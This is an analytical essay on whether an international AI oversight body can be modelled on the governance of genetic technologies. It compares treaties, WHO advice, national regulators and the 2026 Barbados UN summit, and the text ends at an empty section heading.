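# An international oversight body for AI modelled on the governance of genetic technologies: what carries over and what does not

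## What is being proposed, and what a reader needs to know first

International oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that an institution above or between states limits, or at least monitors, how companies and governments build and use AI systems. Several arguments for creating such an institution start from technologies that the world already governs, and one of them starts from genetics. Biologists have agreed to hold back from certain experiments, regulators approve gene therapies one at a time, and international committees publish norms for researchers everywhere. At its simplest, the argument is that genetic technologies have international oversight, so AI should too.

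How much the genetics precedent proves depends on what "oversight" means. A committee that publishes advice cannot stop anyone from ignoring it. A medicines regulator can keep a treatment off the market, but only in its own territory. Scientists who agree among themselves to wait have little beyond reputation and funding to enforce the agreement. People call all three "oversight", and those who cite genetics in the debate about AI do not all mean the same one.

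### Who cites genetics, and for what

Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, a report for the American broadcaster NPR, asked whether AI leaders could follow the gene editing scientists' example. Some AI leaders, including Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic, had been calling for a slowdown. Fountain described their difficulty as a collective action problem in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. AI leaders would be copying a pause and whatever allowed the scientists to agree on one. Fountain only asked whether they could do this, so it would be a mistake to cite the report as a proposal for an institution.

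*The Humility Of Bioscientists*, an April 2026 roundup in Noema magazine, contrasts the "humility and sense of precaution" of researchers in the biosciences with the haste of AI's "hyper-scaling accelerationists". It praises the bioscientists' temperament, which is hard to write into an oversight body's charter.

Two slightly older essays make different proposals. In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* in July 2024, Coral takes as a model the publicly funded international effort that sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. She wants to steer a revolutionary technology towards public benefit, and calls the comparison with nuclear weapons counter-productive. But the Human Genome Project was a research programme that regulated nobody, and laboratories did not need its permission to work on genes. A few months earlier,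 in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, Chehadé (2024) cited DNA research, nuclear energy and the internet as fields where scientists inspired the guardrails, and asked scientists to do the same for AI. On that view, the lesson of genetics is that scientists should take the initiative, but it leaves open what sort of body should result.

Proposals for an international AI body use aviation and nuclear energy as models more often than genetics. *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Stan Karanasios, a professor of information systems at the University of Queensland, argued for a body modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The aviation agency sets safety standards, audits compliance and analyses incidents across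 the industry, while the nuclear agency coordinates standards for safety and security. Karanasios thinks similar structures could bring compulsory third-party audits of AI models and more openness about the technology, though he concedes the result would be imperfect. National authorities, not these agencies, certify aircraft and license reactors, so neither agency is a precedent for an international body that approves AI models.

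In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the international chemical weapons inspectorate, name nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world has governed before. The literature review *International AI Institutions*, which predates all the calls of 2026, covers forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorts them into seven models, from scientific panels to bodies that enforce restrictions. It gives human genetics as an example of setting norms through declarations and guidelines.

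### The call from Barbados

The most prominent current call for AI oversight comes from António Guterres, the Secretary-General of the United Nations (UN), who leaves office at the end of December 2026. On 23 November, at a Special Summit on AI Safety held by the UN and Barbados in Bridgetown, he asked member states "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for AI risk management, "backed by independent and credible oversight", according to the Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026). At the General Assembly's high-level week this year, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

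The UN's own news service reported a much smaller request than finishing a framework in twelve months. In its account, carried by allAfrica as *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Guterres calls on states to "begin discussions". Anyone who cites the Barbados call should say which version they mean.

allAfrica lists six elements of the proposal. States would share a set of safety measures, test models in similar ways and agree on standards and safeguards. Developers would have to disclose some basic information, and independent evaluators would examine and oversee the advanced models. The sixth element is help for countries that could not carry out the other five alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can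 learn from one another. He asked for comparable evaluations and common terminology but would let national approaches differ (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026), so the framework is some way from a world regulator.

News accounts of the summit contain no details about which organisation would host the oversight, what legal form the framework would take, or whether a state or company would be penalised for ignoring it. They also leave out which models would count as "advanced" and whether the overseers could delay a release or only comment on it. Guterres said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety". That sounds like a case for slowing development, but he gave no mechanism for doing so.

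Two other speakers made more concrete proposals, both tied to market access. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted companies to accept, as a condition of sale, a "kill switch" with which her government could cut off access to their models in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they get access to markets. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. The summit's closing document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, according to Xinhua.

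Addressing the Security Council the next day, Guterres named aviation, medicine and nuclear energy as technologies that earned trust "because we acted to hold their makers to account", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He did not name genetics, but medicine covers part of the genetic model, because gene therapies reach patients through medical regulators. In July, at a UN dialogue in Geneva, he had also used the language of medical ethics, describing AI as an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent", according to the remarks the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

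### Four distinctions

Somatic gene therapy changes genes in a patient's body cells, for instance in the blood or the liver, and the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable genome editing means editing eggs, sperm or embryos to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. It does not include laboratory work on embryos that never leads to a pregnancy. People who compare AI with genetic technologies often treat the two as one. The claim that regulators approve genetic treatments one by one refers to somatic therapy. The claim that scientists paused usually refers to heritable editing, which has been the subject of repeated calls for a moratorium, an agreed halt to a defined activity for a set time or until stated conditions are met. An international summit on gene editing in 2015 also set the condition that a use should have "broad societal consensus", meaning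 wide acceptance in society, before it goes ahead. Commercial and scientific interest in editing embryos has since revived. In NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025), the Stanford bioethicist Hank Greely said of the Silicon Valley motto "move fast and break things" that in reproduction "the things you are breaking are babies". His comment suggests that the technology industry can influence how genetics is practised, as well as the reverse.

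**Frontier AI and how it reaches users.** Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on vast amounts of text and other data, using thousands of specialised chips. The computing power needed to train and run a model is usually called compute. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's parameters or "weights", and much of what a regulator can do later depends on who holds that file. Often the developer keeps it on servers it controls and sells access through an app or through an interface that other companies use to build products. The developer can then look for misuse, change the model quickly or cut a customer off. It may also restrict a model to selected customers, or use it only inside the company, where outsiders may not know that it exists. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file, so anyone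 can download, run and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Anyone writing a rule that applies "before release" therefore has to specify which of these events counts as release.

A **supranational body** can bind its member states even when they disagree. For example, a government that loses the vote on a European Union regulation must still apply it. An **intergovernmental body** lets states cooperate while each keeps the power to refuse. Most international organisations are intergovernmental, and *International AI Institutions* distinguishes formal organisations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, from small secretariats that serve a single treaty and from informal groups such as the G7 and G20. One state's refusal can undermine the other states' rules because it makes jurisdiction shopping possible, which means moving an activity to a country whose rules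 allow it or do not mention it. For AI, choosing between the two forms means deciding whether other states could outvote the United States or China. According to the Dominican Republic Post's account of the Barbados summit, international regulation is a long way off because both countries are still trying to lead in AI research.

**Soft law and treaties.** A treaty legally binds only the states that join it, and those states usually have to pass their own laws before it applies to companies or laboratories. Soft law consists of declarations, guidelines and recommendations that set expectations without legal force. Much of the international material on genetics is soft law. The review *International AI Institutions* includes three declarations by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture: on the human genome (1997), human genetic data (2003) and bioethics (2005). It also mentions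 guidelines that scientists wrote for themselves, such as those from the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA and from the International Society for Stem Cell Research, and counts these among the "greater examples of success". Soft law can therefore work, but it provides no legal remedy when somebody breaks it. AI already has some soft law of its own. In September 2026 a group of American technology executives agreed with President Trump to follow a voluntary code of conduct on safety.

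### Five functions as a yardstick

Whether AI should have "something like" the genetic bodies can't be usefully answered without first separating the jobs that such bodies might do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) provides a good starting list of eight functions in two groups. The research and diffusion functions are supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The rule functions are setting safety norms and standards, supporting their implementation, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as compute and data. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, companies that an international body would have to oversee.

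The list needs some changes for a comparison with genetics. It has no entry for a pause, which is what Fountain's question is about. It puts licences under "monitor compliance", next to audits, although giving permission beforehand and checking conduct afterwards are separate jobs, often done by separate offices. Research and access are left out here because they are not oversight, but this excludes the Human Genome Project and much of what was discussed in Bridgetown, such as shared regional pools of AI chips. With these changes, the list has five functions.

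| Function | Meaning | Counterpart in the list by Ho and colleagues | In the Barbados call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | Write norms or rules for building, testing and releasing models | Set norms and standards; support implementation | Yes, the bulk of it |
| Pause | Halt a defined activity for a time or until conditions are met | None | No mechanism |
| Authorise | Give or withhold permission before a product is used or an activity begins | Licences, under "monitor compliance" | Not mentioned |
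| Gather and share information | Keep registers, collect incident reports, assess the evidence | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | Yes: transparency, incidents, near misses |
| Enforce | Find breaches and make them costly | Audits, under "monitor compliance"; control inputs | "Independent oversight", no penalties |

The UN has moved furthest on the information function, with the panel of 40 experts that Guterres presented at the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Standards are the obvious next step, but Ho and colleagues, who rated whether each function might help with each problem, suggest that more is needed. For safe development and use, they rated standards "yes" and monitoring compliance and controlling inputs only "maybe". For the risks that come from competition between states, they rated standards "no" and monitoring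 and controlling inputs "yes". If they are right, a body that only publishes standards would do little about the competition that makes companies and governments unwilling to slow down.

### The order of the questions

A drafter has seven questions to answer, and the order matters because an answer to an early one can make a later one pointless.

1. What can the existing genetic bodies do in fact, as opposed to what people credit them with? Nobody can copy a power that no genetic body holds.
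2. Does AI resemble genetic technology in the respects that make those powers work, such as how many people can carry out the activity, how visible it is and whether anyone can withdraw the product?
3. Should the new body be able to call a pause? If so, the text has to define the activity that stops and the condition on which it starts again.
4. Should developers need authorisation, and for which step: training a model, using it inside the company, selling access or publishing the weights?
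5. What must companies and states report, who receives the reports, and what can the recipients do with them?
6. Who decides whether a use of AI is good for society, and how much disagreement can that decision survive?
7. What happens to a state or company that refuses? Part of the answer is verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that a party is doing what it promised. The rest concerns what refusal would cost, and who is willing to impose that cost on a powerful member.

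## Finding out what the genetic bodies can actually do

There is no world regulator of genetic technology. There are many international texts and committees on genetics, and some bind governments, but none can license a treatment for the whole world or punish a scientist who ignores it. Marchant (2021), in *Global Governance of Human Genome Editing*, reviewed the international mechanisms for human gene editing and concluded that no international body can both adopt and enforce binding rules. Most regulation is national, and Marchant expects that to continue.

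Parts of the genetic model may still be worth copying. Each instrument constrains somebody, even if only by putting a government's reputation at risk. Before borrowing from one, a drafter needs to know who made it, whom it binds and what happens to those who break it.

### A declaration and a treaty, both from 1997

UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) is the text with the widest support. UNESCO's General Conference, where every member state has a seat, adopted it unanimously, and the UN General Assembly later adopted it too. By adopting it, states made what UNESCO's introduction to the text calls a "moral commitment".

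The wording fits that description. Almost every sentence addressed to governments says what they "should" do, such as promote the principles and recognise the value of independent ethics committees. A few provisions are firmer. Article 5 requires consent and an assessment of risks and benefits before any research or treatment affecting a person's genome. Article 11 rules out practices contrary to human dignity, such as the reproductive cloning of human beings, but only invites states and international organisations to work together on identifying such practices and acting against them. The declaration creates no complaints procedure or inspectors, and it sets no penalty for a government that does nothing.

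The declaration does not ban heritable genome editing either. Article 24 gives "germ-line interventions", meaning changes to eggs, sperm or embryos, as an example of a practice that could be contrary to human dignity, and refers the matter to UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee for advice. Marchant reports that the committee has since called on states to agree on a moratorium, at least until the procedures are shown to be safe and effective. The committee had no power to impose one.

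The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), better known as the Oviedo Convention, is a treaty that goes much further. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Article 13 allows an intervention on the human genome only for "preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes", and only if its aim "is not to ...". The first condition excludes enhancement, such as editing a healthy athlete's genome for strength. The second bans heritable genome editing even when the purpose is medical. A treatment that accidentally altered a patient's eggs or sperm would not in itself break the rule, because the second condition covers only what the treatment aims to do.

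The convention leaves enforcement to the states. Under Articles 23 to 25, each state must give its courts the means to stop a breach quickly, allow injured people fair compensation and provide for "appropriate sanctions", whose severity its legislature decides. The European Court of Human Rights may give advisory opinions on what the convention means when a government or the convention's committee asks for one, but it cannot try a researcher or fine a state under this treaty. The Council's Secretary General may demand that a state explain how its law puts the convention into effect, but Article 30 attaches no consequence to a poor explanation. A state can leave at any time by giving notice, and its obligations end three to four months later.

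By 14 November 2025, 31 states had ratified the convention, most recently Armenia, according to the Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications* (2025). Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Sweden and Ukraine had signed but not ratified it, so they are not bound by its rules. Germany, Russia and the United Kingdom had not signed. The chart shows no signature or ratification by the United States, Canada, Japan or Australia, and it does not list China. Among the largest scientific powers, the only binding international ban on heritable editing therefore applies just to France.

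Older accounts give 29 ratifications, and Marchant counts only 23 of those states as fully committed because six had entered reservations. Subtracting those six is misleading for heritable editing. The reservations of Croatia, Denmark, Norway and Türkiye concern matters such as whether a child may donate bone marrow to a parent, and Armenia's recent one concerns choosing a baby's sex. None of these five reservations releases a state from Article 13.

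Some countries outside the convention still ban heritable editing. Germany and the United Kingdom both do so in their own legislation, as *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing* points out. It was published by the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy organisation that wants firm limits on the technology. These countries have declined an international obligation to keep the prohibition, so their parliaments can repeal it without first leaving a treaty.

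Drafters of a new treaty might overlook Article 32 of the convention, which requires a committee to examine the text within five years of its entry into force and then at intervals the committee chooses. One such review, of Article 13, began in November 2020. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) record that the committee took account of the new science and saw no case for changing the rule. It clarified that the article covers research as well as treatment, so nobody may use an edited embryo, egg or sperm cell to start a pregnancy, even in an experiment. An amendment would have bound only the states that accepted it. Reviewers must revisit the rule, but it stays in force until states act, unlike a moratorium, which can lapse if nobody renews it.

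### A permit system for modified organisms

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety comes closest to what people seem to imagine when they talk about international permission for genetic technology. States adopted it in 2000 under the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity, and it took effect in 2003. It governs the movement of living modified organisms across borders. These are organisms, such as seeds, fish or microbes, that carry a new combination of genetic material made with modern biotechnology. The protocol does not cover the editing of human beings, or medicines for people that other international agreements or organisations cover.

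Its central procedure, called "advance informed agreement", applies before the first shipment of an organism that the importer intends to release into the environment, such as seed for planting. It works as follows.

1. The exporting country notifies the competent authority of the importing country in writing, or makes the exporter do so. The notice describes the organism, the modification and the intended use, and includes a risk assessment.
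2. The importing country acknowledges the notice within 90 days and states whether it will decide under its own domestic rules or under the protocol's procedure.
3. The importing country makes sure that a scientific risk assessment supports its decision. It may require the exporter to carry out the assessment and to pay for it.
4. Within 270 days of the notice, the importing country approves the import, with or without conditions, or prohibits it. It may also ask for more information or extend the deadline. It sends the decision to the party that gave notice and to the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online exchange open to all countries.
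5. The importing country can change its decision later in the light of new scientific information, and the exporter can ask it to reconsider.

Two rules protect importing countries with small or slow administrations. A country's failure to reply does not count as consent, and the country can refuse an import even if the possible harm is scientifically uncertain.

So the protocol does provide for authorisation, but the importing state grants it, and only for its own territory. The treaty supplies the procedure and guarantees the right to refuse. No international office examines the organism, and one country's refusal does not stop another from accepting the same seed. The procedure also has large gaps. It does not cover organisms in transit or those bound for contained use in a laboratory. Organisms intended for food, animal feed or processing, such as shipments of modified maize and soya,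 fall under a lighter system of notices through the Clearing-House.

Each party to the protocol must have domestic measures to prevent and penalise illegal shipments, and a country that receives one can ask the country of origin to take it back or destroy it at the country of origin's expense. A compliance committee advises and assists states that fall short. More than 170 parties have joined, many more than have ratified the Oviedo Convention. The United States, Canada and Argentina, all major growers of modified crops, have not joined. The protocol still affects their exporters when they sell to a country that applies it, because the buyer's government controls the border. An import rule can therefore affect companies whose governments have not joined, provided the product must pass a point where somebody can stop it.

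### The WHO committee

In December 2018, shortly after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth in China of babies from edited embryos, the World Health Organization (WHO) set up an expert committee on governing human genome editing. Safety and efficacy were outside the committee's remit. Its 18 members came from all the organisation's regions, and a former head of the American medicines regulator and a South African judge co-chaired it. Over two years, the committee held two online consultations and produced a governance framework, WHO's *Human genome editing* (2021), and a companion volume of nine recommendations.

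The framework is essentially a manual for people who already have some authority. It sets out thirteen kinds of tool, including legislation, court rulings, conditions on research funding, patent licences and cooperation with journal publishers. Seven scenarios show how the tools might apply, for example to a trial for sickle-cell disease or to a clinic selling unproven treatments. Legislatures, courts, funders and publishers hold these tools, and the committee held none of them. On heritable editing, the framework raises questions about criminal and civil penalties and about permission across jurisdictions, according to *Points to consider in the development of national human genome editing policy*. These questions are useful to a ministry drafting a law, but the ministry has to find the answers itself.

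Even WHO did not bind itself to the framework, which carries a notice that it "does not necessarily represent the decisions or the policies of WHO". People who refer to "the WHO's rules on gene editing" are therefore describing advice from a temporary committee. WHO did adopt one of the committee's interim recommendations, for a registry of clinical trials.

Advice of this kind can still have effects. Marchant describes WHO as more advisory than regulatory, but thinks its framework could set a standard of care for countries and scientists considering genome editing. He cites WHO's work on transplanting animal organs into people as an earlier case where unenforceable guidance had influence. That influence depends on national regulators and professional bodies adopting the advice, and a government that wants to use lax rules to attract clinics has no reason to do so.

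### Two bodies that the 2020 commission proposed

The most detailed design for an international body in this field comes from the International Commission on the Clinical Use of Human Germline Genome Editing, which the American national academies of science and medicine and Britain's Royal Society convened after the 2018 announcement. Its report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), describes the steps a responsible country would follow if it decided to allow heritable editing. The commission did not say that any country should allow it, but held that national decisions alone would not be enough, partly because patients would travel to wherever the procedure became available. The first cases would also be so few, perhaps 10 to 20, that researchers would have to pool results from several countries to learn much from them.

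The commission therefore asked for an International Scientific Advisory Panel. The panel would meet at least once a year and would have five tasks:

- recommending what further research the field needs before it can move to the next stage;
- giving national regulators information for their own assessments;
- helping to standardise studies so that researchers can compare and pool the data;
- advising on how to follow up the children over the long term;
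- reviewing the outcomes of any permitted uses and the risks of going further.

The proposed body would include geneticists, fertility doctors, lawyers and ethicists. The commission thought it would also benefit from members of the public, including people from genetic disease and disability communities. It would have no standing unless national governments endorsed it.

A separate body would judge new classes of use. It would act at what the commission called "thresholds", the lines between uses that people currently accept and uses that they do not. The first threshold is any use in human reproduction, which the commission would have limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene. Later ones would open the procedure to more couples or more conditions. Before each threshold was crossed, the body would convene an international discussion and recommend whether to proceed. The commission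 separated this job from the scientific panel's because evidence of safety cannot settle whether a wider use is acceptable. Widening the use also changes whom it affects, so disability groups and social scientists need a place in the discussion alongside laboratory experts. The commission said that WHO, UNESCO and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, had the right experience to host the body.

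Both bodies would only advise, and each country would make its own decision. The commission suggested a way to give the advice some force. Under its eighth recommendation, a country considering heritable editing should have a system in which independent international assessments inform the decision, and those assessments should indicate that the technology is ready for consideration. If a country wrote that condition into law, its regulator could not approve an application until the panel had reported favourably. The panel would then have a partial veto in that country, which the national parliament could withdraw.

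Governments appear to have created neither body. The commission left open who would convene the panel, what its terms of reference would be and who would pay for it, and nobody appears to have settled these points since. In March 2023, the organisers of the third international summit on genome editing found that the governance frameworks for responsible use of heritable editing were still not in place (Soni, 2024, *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Smith and Hunt's *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing* (August 2026) still gave unresolved governance concerns as one of its three main reasons for waiting at least ten more years.

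### Who licenses a gene therapy

National or regional regulators run the strict, product-by-product approval that people admire in somatic gene therapy. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a human trial before it starts, and an ethics board and a biosafety committee at the institution must also review it. The developer then applies to the FDA again before selling the treatment. Japan, China, India and European countries also regulate these therapies closely, according to the National Academies and the Royal Society.

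Casgevy, a treatment that edits a patient's blood-forming stem cells to relieve sickle-cell disease, needed separate approval in each jurisdiction because there is no world licence. Britain's regulator approved it in November 2023, the FDA in December, and the European Commission in February 2024. None of the three could have obliged another to follow its decision.

The European Union is a partial exception to the national pattern. The European Medicines Agency assesses gene therapies for the whole Union, and the Commission then decides whether to authorise them in every member state. This system depends on decades of European integration, including a common market and a court whose judgments the member states accept. Anyone proposing a similar system for AI would have to explain what could replace that market and court among states that share neither.

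Regulators in different parts of the world ask for similar evidence, partly because of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose members and observers include regulatory agencies, industry bodies and international organisations. An expert working group drafts a technical document, and the regulators among the members turn it into a draft guideline. After consultation and revision, the council adopts the final text, and regulators apply it in their own jurisdictions. The ICH's guideline on good clinical practice is a well-known example. A company can therefore prepare much of the same evidence for several authorities, though each still makes its own decision.

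Marchant thinks this arrangement works well enough to leave little need for international governance of somatic editing, because national systems are already similar and deal with most of the concerns. If that is right, somatic therapy is a poor argument for a new international body. Its success came from capable national agencies that learned to use common technical standards, so it better supports building such agencies for AI and connecting them.

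Heritable editing would fit less neatly into this system because it would take place in fertility clinics, and the regulation of fertility medicine varies far more between countries. In a 2018 survey by the International Federation of Fertility Societies, which the National Academies and the Royal Society cite, 64 per cent of the countries that responded had legislation on assisted reproduction. The United Kingdom has a dedicated authority that approves each genetic condition for which clinics may test embryos, and its list has passed 600 entries. In the United States, clinics offer fertility treatment as ordinary medical practice, without needing a regulator's approval, and no federal rule limits the conditions for which they may test embryos.

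### What national laws prohibit

Most prohibitions on heritable editing are national, since there is so little at the international level. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) reports the best count, in which a search for policies in 106 countries found relevant documents in 96. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Assessing the Global Policy Landscape for Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by one of the paper's four authors, breaks the figures down.

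| Policy | Editing to start a pregnancy | Laboratory editing only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibits | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibits, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Permits | 0 | 11 |
| Indeterminate | 3 | 6 |
| Countries with a policy on the question | 78 | 40 |

Of the 78 surveyed countries that had a policy on heritable editing, 75 (96 per cent) prohibited it. Anyone quoting that percentage should include the denominator, because the figure leaves out 28 surveyed countries with no policy on the question and roughly half the world's countries, which were not surveyed. A clinic looking for a permissive jurisdiction would be interested in those countries.

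The word "prohibits" also covers rules of very different strength. The researchers counted guidelines, codes and ratified treaties together with legislation and regulations, so one country's prohibition may carry a prison sentence while another's only affects whether an ethics committee approves a study. Some prohibitions are temporary. In the United States, a clause in Congress's spending legislation stops the FDA from considering applications, and it lapses unless renewed every year. Other prohibitions come from laws that predate modern editing tools, and their meaning is open to argument. Soni gives the example of a South African statute against cloning, which forbids manipulating genetic material "to achieve the reproduction of a human being". Those words ban heritable editing if read broadly, but not if "reproduction" means copying an existing person.

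South Africa also provided the most notable change after the survey. In May 2024 it published new research ethics guidelines. According to *South Africa amended its research guidelines* (Baylis and Hasson, 2024), these appeared to make it the first country to explicitly permit the creation of genetically modified children. Scientists and ethicists in the country objected, and by August 2025 the national ethics council had replaced the passage with a note that further consultation was needed. No international body had the authority to force this change. It happened because the council was willing to listen to criticism from home and abroad.

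Commentators disagree about how much the survey bears on the prospects for an international rule. Marcy Darnovsky, one of two survey authors who work at the Center for Genetics and Society, argued in the center's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* that with such wide agreement "a global agreement could be within reach". Marchant calls a new treaty, ban or moratorium unrealistic. He points to the attempt in the early 2000s to ban human cloning through the UN, which failed over how to define the banned procedures and enforce the ban, even though hardly anyone defended reproductive cloning. He also expects the present consensus to break down once heritable editing looks safe, because many governments object to the risk more than to the practice itself.

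Marchant's argument is stronger on the question of a new institution. The survey shows that states can separately adopt similar rules, but they gave up little by doing so, since nobody could offer safe heritable editing anyway. It gives no evidence that they would let an outside body hold them to those rules once the technology had become useful.

### Which functions the instruments perform

Set against the five functions from the previous section, the instruments look like this.

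| Instrument | Whom it binds | Set standards | Pause | Authorise | Gather and share information | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO declaration | Nobody | Yes, as principles | No | No | Ethical advice | No |
| Oviedo Convention | 31 states | Yes | Ban on heritable editing, with no end date | Left to national bodies | Explanations on request | Through national courts |
| Cartagena Protocol | More than 170 parties | Yes, for procedure and risk assessment | No | Yes, by the importing state | Yes | Mainly through national law |
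| WHO committee's framework | Nobody | Yes, as advice | No | No | Advice; led to a trial registry | No |
| Bodies proposed in 2020 | Nobody | Advice only | Could advise against the next step | No | Yes, the main task | No |
| ICH guidelines | Nobody until regulators adopt them | Yes, technical | No | No | Through expert groups | No |
| National and regional medicines regulators | Developers in their territory | Yes | Can halt a trial | Yes | Yes | Yes |

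Only the last row shows real powers in every column, and it describes national authorities, which have no power outside their own countries. The two treaties apply to individual laboratories and companies through these authorities, so a country with no working regulator gets little from ratifying either treaty. This is one reason why a proposal for AI needs to address national capacity before, or at least alongside, the design of an international body.

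The table leaves out informal pressure, which Marchant considers probably the strongest restraint on heritable editing at present. Scientists who defy the consensus risk their careers. Leading journals ask authors who edit human embryos for an ethics statement and send the manuscript to an ethics consultant, so a researcher who breaks the guidelines may be unable to publish. A similar norm, against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days, began as a recommendation by ethics committees. Twelve countries wrote it into law, and researchers in many others have followed it without being legally required to. Such pressure has less effect on private clinics that want customers than on people who want recognition from their colleagues.

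Specialists in genetics are still asking for the kind of body that some advocates of AI regulation believe they already have. *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances*, an October 2026 article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, describes a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA by Lainie Friedman Ross, a bioethicist at the University of Rochester, and Emily Packard Dawson. They argue that research and commercial interest in heritable editing are moving faster than the science and oversight needed to evaluate them, and that national rules are uneven. Academies in the United States and Britain have already drawn up shared principles and standards, a description that fits the work of the 2020 commission. Ross and Dawson want somebody to put these into practice, with "credible international oversight".

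The news report's opening sentence mentions "enforceable international rules", but the report goes on to describe a weaker demand for credible oversight. A respected advisory panel could meet that demand, whereas enforceable rules need someone who can impose a penalty. In Barbados a month later, Guterres also left open whether oversight of AI should be advisory or enforceable.

Part of the genetic model is only a proposal. Anyone drafting an AI proposal can still borrow the 2020 commission's division of labour, in which one body assesses the science and another considers whether a new class of use is acceptable. The draft should present this design as untested, because no such body has yet had to give a government an unwelcome answer.

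## Testing whether AI resembles genetic technology where it matters

A drafter needs to know whether a particular tool that works on genetic technology, such as a licence or a ban, would also work on AI models. Some people who worked on the genetic bodies see AI as the same problem. Metzl, who served on the WHO's committee on genome editing, writes that "the same questions arise" in artificial intelligence, such as how to govern a powerful innovation without suffocating it. He is right, but questions that broad arise for almost any powerful technology, and the answers can differ from one technology to another.

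### How an argument from analogy works

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy as one that starts from known similarities between a source and a target and concludes that the target probably shares some further feature of the source. Here the source is genetic technology, the target is AI, and the further feature is that a certain kind of oversight works. Bad analogies also have this form, and the philosopher Mary Hesse added conditions that help separate them from good ones. The known similarities must be causally connected to the further feature, and the target must not lack anything essential to that connection.

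An oversight tool that worked in genetics did so because of certain features of the technology it governed, so it will work for AI only if AI shares those features. Other similarities between AI and genetic technology, however many there are, don't strengthen the case for using the tool.

Courts often reason this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a ginger beer manufacturer liable to a customer who fell ill because there was a dead snail in the bottle. The manufacturer was liable because carelessness in the factory could foreseeably hurt customers, who had no chance to examine the drink first. Judges later extended the rule to engineers whose bad repair work made a lift collapse. They did not apply it to a defective crane, because the injured workman had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. A lift is no more like ginger beer than a crane is, but the rule covered the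 lift because its users also had no chance to examine it for defects.

A surface likeness can mislead even when it is accurate. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited, since they orbit the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in several cases have moons. All of that is true of Mars, but having moons has little bearing on whether anything can live there. The popular argument for modelling AI oversight on genetics has the same weakness. Both technologies are new and powerful, both develop faster than the law, and in both some leading figures have asked for restraint. Those likenesses explain why people want oversight, but not why oversight of gene therapy works. A medicines regulator can keep an unsafe gene therapy away from patients because the therapy has a known manufacturer, a fixed composition and a hospital where staff administer it.

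### Who does the work, and what they make

Academic laboratories do much of the research on genome editing, and fertility clinics would carry out heritable editing if a country allowed it. A few very large companies build frontier AI. An overseer can inspect a handful of companies more easily than thousands of clinics. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal that takes advantage of this concentration. Under it, an American statute would apply to large AI developers as companies instead of to particular models or uses.

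Professional pressures restrain AI companies much less than geneticists, because the companies are funded by investors and customers and don't need journals or grants. Governments can impose stronger penalties. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene editing method CRISPR, recalls in Noema that the Chinese government closed the laboratory of the scientist behind the first gene-edited babies, cancelled his funding and jailed him. A government would find it much harder to treat a company this way if it relied on that company for economic growth or military strength.

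The products differ even more than the producers. Casgevy treats patients with a specific disease, so a regulator can ask whether they get better and what side effects they suffer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has no comparable purpose. Its developers trained it across "hundreds of downstream domains", according to the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and advertise it for writing software, creating 3D scenes and doing financial research. No single outcome would show that the model is safe and effective. An AI system that only processes insurance claims is closer to a medicine in this respect, which is one reason some people would regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

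### How harm reaches people, and how fast models change

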